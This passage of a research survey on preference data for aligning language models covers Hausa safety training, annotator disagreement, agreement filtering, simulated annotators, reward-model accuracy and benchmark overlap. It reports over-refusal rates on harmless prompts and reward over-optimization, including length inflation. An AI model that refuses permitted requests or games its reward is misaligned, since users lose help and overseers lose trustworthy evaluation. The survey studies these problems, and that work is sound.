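Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, tested quality against quantity in Hausa, a major West African language. They machine-translated 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and human editors corrected 3,000 of them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the corrected examples alone and on all 10,000, using SFT and then DPO. Google's Gemini judged the replies to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Helpfulness and language quality are scored from 0 to 1.

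| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| SFT and DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT and DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Every version, including the untrained one, refused all 500 harmful prompts, though the untrained version often couldn't produce a coherent answer in Hausa. The refusal rate therefore doesn't show which version was better aligned.

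The uncorrected examples helped SFT a great deal and DPO hardly at all. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this to what each method learns from. SFT imitates the chosen response, so 7,000 more of them taught the model more Hausa, even with translation errors. DPO learns from the contrast between the two responses, and in the added pairs both were safe. Machine translation tends to soften harmful language, and the editors had restored the harmful meaning of the rejected responses only in the corrected set. DPO could therefore learn from the extra pairs that one safe answer was better than another, but not how to tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

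This explanation is plausible, but the table shows that after DPO both models scored almost the same as the untrained model on all three measures, so DPO may have undone most of what SFT had taught. If so, better pairs might not have helped either. The experiment also had no set of 10,000 corrected examples, so it shows the effect of adding noisy data but not how much of that effect came from the noise.

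The researchers also dropped four harm categories from the English source, including privacy violations and animal abuse, because they judged them irrelevant in a Hausa context. If that judgment was wrong, checking individual pairs would not reveal it.

### When annotators disagree about values

Annotators can also differ because they want different things. Suppose someone asks whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid the last loan. One response says yes, for the sake of the family, and the other says no. If 70% of annotators prefer the second response, a developer who treats the majority view as correct will count the other 30% of labels as noise, even though everyone read carefully and answered honestly.

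Asking the same annotators again would help to distinguish random errors from settled differences of opinion. An annotator who makes random errors 30% of the time will repeat their own answer only 58% of the time, while one with a settled view will nearly always repeat it. Most preference datasets don't allow this check, because each annotator sees a pair only once.

Im and Li (2024) write in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* that such diversity is "not noise to be averaged out". Standard training averages it out anyway, because it fits a single score to everyone's choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the resulting model may not even satisfy users on average. Suppose 60% of users prefer response A by a margin of 2, and 40% prefer B by a margin of 8. Under Bradley–Terry, A wins about 53% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it higher.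 But users would be better off with B on average, by a margin of 2. Once a preference is clear, comparisons barely reflect its strength, so more labels wouldn't correct the ranking.

### How many examples each value needs

Im and Li also ask how much data DPO needs as the number of values grows. In their theory, each value has two clusters of statements, one that fits the value and one that goes against it. For caution about money, for example, the model should learn to agree with statements in favour of safe investments and disagree with statements in favour of large gambles. With $K$ values and $Q$ training examples in each cluster, they show that the share of new statements the model gets wrong is at most

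$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q/45}$$

To keep this below 5%, ten values require about 880 examples per cluster, 100 values about 1,000, and 1,000 values about 1,110. The number needed for each value grows only with the logarithm of $K$, because a few more examples offset the extra chances of getting some value wrong. The whole dataset must still grow slightly faster than the number of values, from about 18,000 examples for ten values to 200,000 for 100 and 2.2 million for 1,000.

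These figures show how the requirement grows, but they aren't targets for a real dataset. The formula holds only with a certain probability, and Im and Li's simplified version guarantees nothing until each cluster has at least 160,000 examples. They also assume that DPO adjusts only the model's last layer, that the model represents different values in unrelated directions, and that every value has the same number of examples. When they examined a model's representations of personality statements, they found some support for the assumption about directions. The assumption of equal numbers is less realistic. In a dataset of 20,000 examples, a value that accounts for 1% of them has only 100 per cluster.

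More importantly, the theory assumes that people agree. Each value concerns its own kind of statement and has one right side, so the formula describes what it takes to cover many values, not to reconcile conflicting ones. If two groups want opposite answers to the question about the brother, no choice of $Q$ will let one model give both groups the answer they prefer, unless it has information about who is asking.

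### What filtering for agreement removes

Filtering for agreement reduces the share of minority views just as it reduces the share of mistakes. If three annotators judge the question about the loan and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, the minority's share of the labels falls from 30% to 7%, or to 1.4% with five annotators.

The filter also changes which questions remain. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on a fifth of the pairs, and 95% agree on the rest. After the same three-person filter, the contested pairs make up about a tenth of the dataset. The model then trains on fewer questions where a careful answer would have to acknowledge more than one view.

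Filtering with a reward model can be even stricter. If the model has learned the majority view, it will score the majority's preferred response higher every time, and a filter like UltraMix's will remove every label from the minority. Djuhera and colleagues' benchmarks mostly have a correct answer, so their scores would improve when this filter removes mistakes but couldn't reflect the loss of minority opinions.

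A developer can reduce the loss by filtering pairs that have an objective answer differently from pairs that don't. Liu and colleagues' pipeline for cleaning public pairs recorded whether each pair had an objective answer and how controversial it was. A developer could use that information to remove disputed labels about facts or whether code works, while keeping both sides of a dispute about family loyalty. The developer would still need a training method that doesn't average the conflicting labels into one score.

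## How far the experiments can be trusted

Most experiments on preference data use a reward model or an LLM judge as a stand-in for people, to label the data, grade the trained model, or both. If the stand-in differs from people in a way that favours one dataset over another, repeating the experiment with the same stand-in will produce the same error.

### What simulated annotators leave out

A gold reward model gives every response a fixed score, but people often have no settled view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. When they had first found one response only "slightly better", their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers left such pairs out of their tests. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators answer without having a preference. When the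 researchers removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They add that two annotators can both be consistent while one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other comforting, a difference that repeating the question wouldn't reveal.

A simulator that follows the Bradley–Terry formula reproduces some of human annotators' inconsistency, because it chooses almost at random between close responses, but it doesn't get tired. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two methods of learning a person's style from their edits to summaries. With simulated editors, both methods beat a baseline after a single round. With 30 people, only one method improved over time, and its eight participants had mostly cut sentences, which the researchers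 interpreted as a sign of fatigue. The task involved edits rather than preference pairs, but annotators who judge hundreds of pairs probably get tired too.

Shared blind spots are a bigger problem when the same model labels the preference pairs and grades the trained models. Suppose this gold model scores long answers too highly. A selection method that picks pairs with very different lengths will teach the trained model that bias quickly, so the method will look efficient whether or not people like the result. *PILAF* (2025), for example, reports cutting annotation and computing costs by over 40%, but the same Skywork reward model labelled the pairs and scored the trained models. DeepMind's tenfold saving has the same weakness.

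### An experiment repeated with people

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, trained models on simulated labels and then trained some of them again on 10,000 human comparisons. Their simulator used 13 differently prompted language models and reversed a quarter of the labels at random. The order of the methods hardly changed when people replaced the simulator, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across all the systems, including some they hadn't trained. The size of the gains differed more. The table shows win rates against text-davinci-003.

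| Model | Simulated judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| 10,000-example model after RLHF on simulated labels | 46.8% | 43% |
| 10,000-example model after RLHF on human labels | not reported | 55.1% |

RLHF on simulated labels raised the win rate by 10 points when simulated judges scored it, but did not raise it when people did. The simulated judges also preferred the model trained on more SFT examples, while people preferred the one trained on fewer. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so this second disagreement could be chance, and it concerns SFT examples rather than preference pairs. It is still a reason to distrust small differences between datasets that only a simulator has judged.

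A simulator can agree with people often and still be unrealistic. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did (65% and 66%), but it was far more consistent than people. When Dubois and colleagues trained on labels from people or from their noisy simulator, win rates rose and then fell as over-optimization set in. With GPT-4's labels, win rates never fell, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than reinforcement learning, although people preferred reinforcement learning. OpenAI saw over-optimization with a single gold model, so consistent labels don't always hide it. When they do, they also hide a benefit of more data, because over-optimization shrinks as comparisons are added.

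Xu and colleagues came closer than most to testing a label-saving method with people. They used real human judgments for the targeted labels but took them from existing datasets, so nobody labelled pairs while the method was running. They also used an LLM to grade the final models. I would therefore treat figures such as "ten times fewer labels" as rough at best.

 The flattening of returns is on firmer ground, because Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern with human labels.

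### Benchmark scores and better reward models

Many studies evaluate a reward model only by how often it ranks benchmark pairs correctly. Liu and colleagues, in the paper introducing Skywork-Reward-V2, compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and a set of newer tests. Models with higher RewardBench scores generally did better on the newer tests, but an increase from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench could come with higher, lower or unchanged results on the newer tests. For example, ArmoRM beats GPT-4o on RewardBench by 90.4 to 86.7, but averages 63.5 on six newer tests, compared with GPT-4o's 67.7. Of the 20 models with the highest RewardBench scores, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the leaderboard contains fewer independent successes than it seems to.

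A reward model's accuracy is linked even more weakly to the performance of the language model trained with it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better Arena Hard score after RLHF. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's later performance was only 0.22 to 0.38 on three benchmarks. But on one of them, all the reward models were between 73% and 76% accurate, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation.

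In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 models to answer factual questions, using reward models trained for different lengths of time. Their evidence is thin because they used only one dataset, and the reward models that graded the results were 70 to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best of those under test (69 to 77%).

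### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a better explanation. In a simplified model where each response has its own adjustable score, reinforcement learning pushes the score of response $y$ by

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the language model writes $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the model's responses. If all the likely responses have almost the same reward, every push is close to zero.

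Suppose a language model writes a good answer half the time, a mediocre one half the time, and gibberish almost never. One reward model scores them 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.49 and −1. Both rank the three correctly, but the first pushes the good answer up by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the second by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, or 50 times less. This is because nearly all of the second reward model's range separates the two answers from gibberish, which the language model almost never writes.

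Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the spread of rewards over a model's own responses. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance. To test the idea, they trained reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, varying the share of response pairs from the 2.8-billion-parameter language model they wanted to improve. They used ArmoRM both to label the pairs and as the true reward.

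| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the language model | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the language model | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the language model | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

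The squeezed version of ArmoRM never ranked a pair wrongly, yet it raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the trained reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and negatively with accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

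The first three rows matter most for choosing data. A benchmark made of other models' responses would rank the on-policy dataset last, although that dataset produced the most accurate reward model for this language model's own responses. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model differed from one language model to another, so no single leaderboard can identify the best dataset for every language model.

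Accuracy still matters, because with a less accurate reward model the true reward stops rising sooner and may fall if training continues. Best-of-N uses only the reward model's ranking, so a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice there, and the variance problem doesn't affect the best-of-N curves that Aouad and colleagues measured.

Some errors in a reward model can even help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a language model that often writes a decent answer worth 0.8 and very rarely an excellent one worth 1. Reinforcement learning first makes the decent answer almost certain and can then stall there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the decent answer a low score prevents this stall. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that should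 be harmless. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gains from training better, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Both studies mainly used ArmoRM as the true reward, though it scored only 60.6 on a test of real human preferences in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Shang and colleagues saw similar trends when a GPT model judged win rates, so the finding doesn't depend on ArmoRM alone. The finding weakens conclusions that rest only on reward-model accuracy, such as Shen and colleagues' result that reward models tolerate many wrong labels. Skywork's curation results are better supported, because the new reward model also improved a language model in reinforcement learning.

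### Test prompts in the training data

Overlap between preference data and benchmarks is well documented. In their first Skywork paper, Liu and colleagues searched for prompts that shared a run of more than seven words with a RewardBench prompt. They found 15,349 in Preference 700K (a popular mixture of public datasets), 2,394 in Nectar, and 5,402 in their own set of about 80,000 pairs. The cause is unclear, but a language model generated many of the matching prompts in the Skywork set, and RewardBench's maintainers suspect that this model may have been trained on the benchmark's prompts.

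Removing most of the training prompts that overlapped with RewardBench didn't lower the scores of Liu and colleagues' reward models. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 92.5 to 93.1 on the benchmark, and the 27-billion-parameter model from 93.8 to 94.3. The overlap may have given no advantage because a matching prompt doesn't always come with the benchmark's responses or labels. This test covered only one dataset, so overlap could still raise the scores of models trained on others. *RewardBench 2* (2025) avoids the problem by using human prompts that hadn't appeared elsewhere.

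The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also lists an overlap between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA. This overlap affects Melikidze and colleagues' results, since TruthfulQA was one of the two benchmarks that accounted for most of their best DPO gains. All their selection rules drew on the same prompts, so the overlap alone can't explain why one rule beat another. But it makes a higher TruthfulQA score weaker evidence that a model will be truthful on new questions.

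### What "10% of the data" is compared with

Claims that a small share of a dataset is enough depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a team selects 6,000 pairs from a pool of 60,000 and gets these invented win rates:

| Training run | Pairs processed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Selected 6,000, two passes | 12,000 | 60% |
| Full set, two passes | 120,000 | 56% |
| Random 6,000, two passes | 12,000 | 58% |
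| Full set, stopped after the same number of steps | 12,000 | 59% |
| Full set, best training length | 40,000 | 62% |

The team could truthfully report that a selected 10% of the data beat the full set by 4 points, but half of that lead doesn't come from selection, since a random 10% also beat the full set by 2 points. When both runs train for the same number of steps, the lead falls to 1 point, and when the full set gets its best training length, the selected pairs lose by 2. The team should then tune the selected run as well. If that raised its score to 61%, the team could claim that a tenth of the data came within a point of the full set, which is still useful. With about 800 test prompts, even the original 4-point lead could be due to chance.

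The comparison also depends on labeling costs. Liu and colleagues assume that a human label costs 50 cents and a language model's label costs 5 cents. A team that scores all 60,000 pairs with a language model and then buys human labels for the best 6,000 spends $3,000 on each kind of label. The same $6,000 would buy human labels for 12,000 random pairs. The equal-steps run in the table used 12,000 random pairs once each, so at equal cost selection is ahead by only 1 point. If the selection method needs human labels for all 60,000 pairs before it can choose, the team spends $30,000 on labels and saves only training time.

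*ActiveDPO* (2025) points out that human labels usually cost far more than the computing needed to choose which pairs to label. This is a good argument for selection when people do the labelling and scoring takes little compute, but a weak one when an LLM judge does the labelling. Either way, experiments need a random baseline, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* shows that random selection can outperform more elaborate methods. It is therefore doubtful that a small selected set beats the whole pool, though there is better support, at least for offline DPO, for the claim that well-chosen pairs beat the same number of random or ordinary ones.

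### Small models and stylish answers

Most of these experiments trained models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and model size can affect the results. In *WorldPM*, more votes helped on all the objective tests only at 72 billion parameters. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mainly by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Some datasets may therefore look worse in experiments with small reward models than they would if a large developer used them.

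Win rates also measure some qualities much better than others. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), LLM judges gave an overall verdict and separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the models they judged, the style score correlated perfectly with the overall score, while most models had nearly identical safety scores. Human judges don't fully solve this, because crowdworkers also preferred longer answers in a study by Dubois and colleagues.

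A high win rate can hide a loss of ability, as it did when one model in the online DPO experiments stopped writing anything. Evidence that a dataset improves helpfulness or style is therefore little help in judging its effect on honesty or safety, which fewer of the experiments tested directly. *AIR* reports gains of only about 2 points on questions with checkable answers, but those gains don't depend on a judge's preferences.
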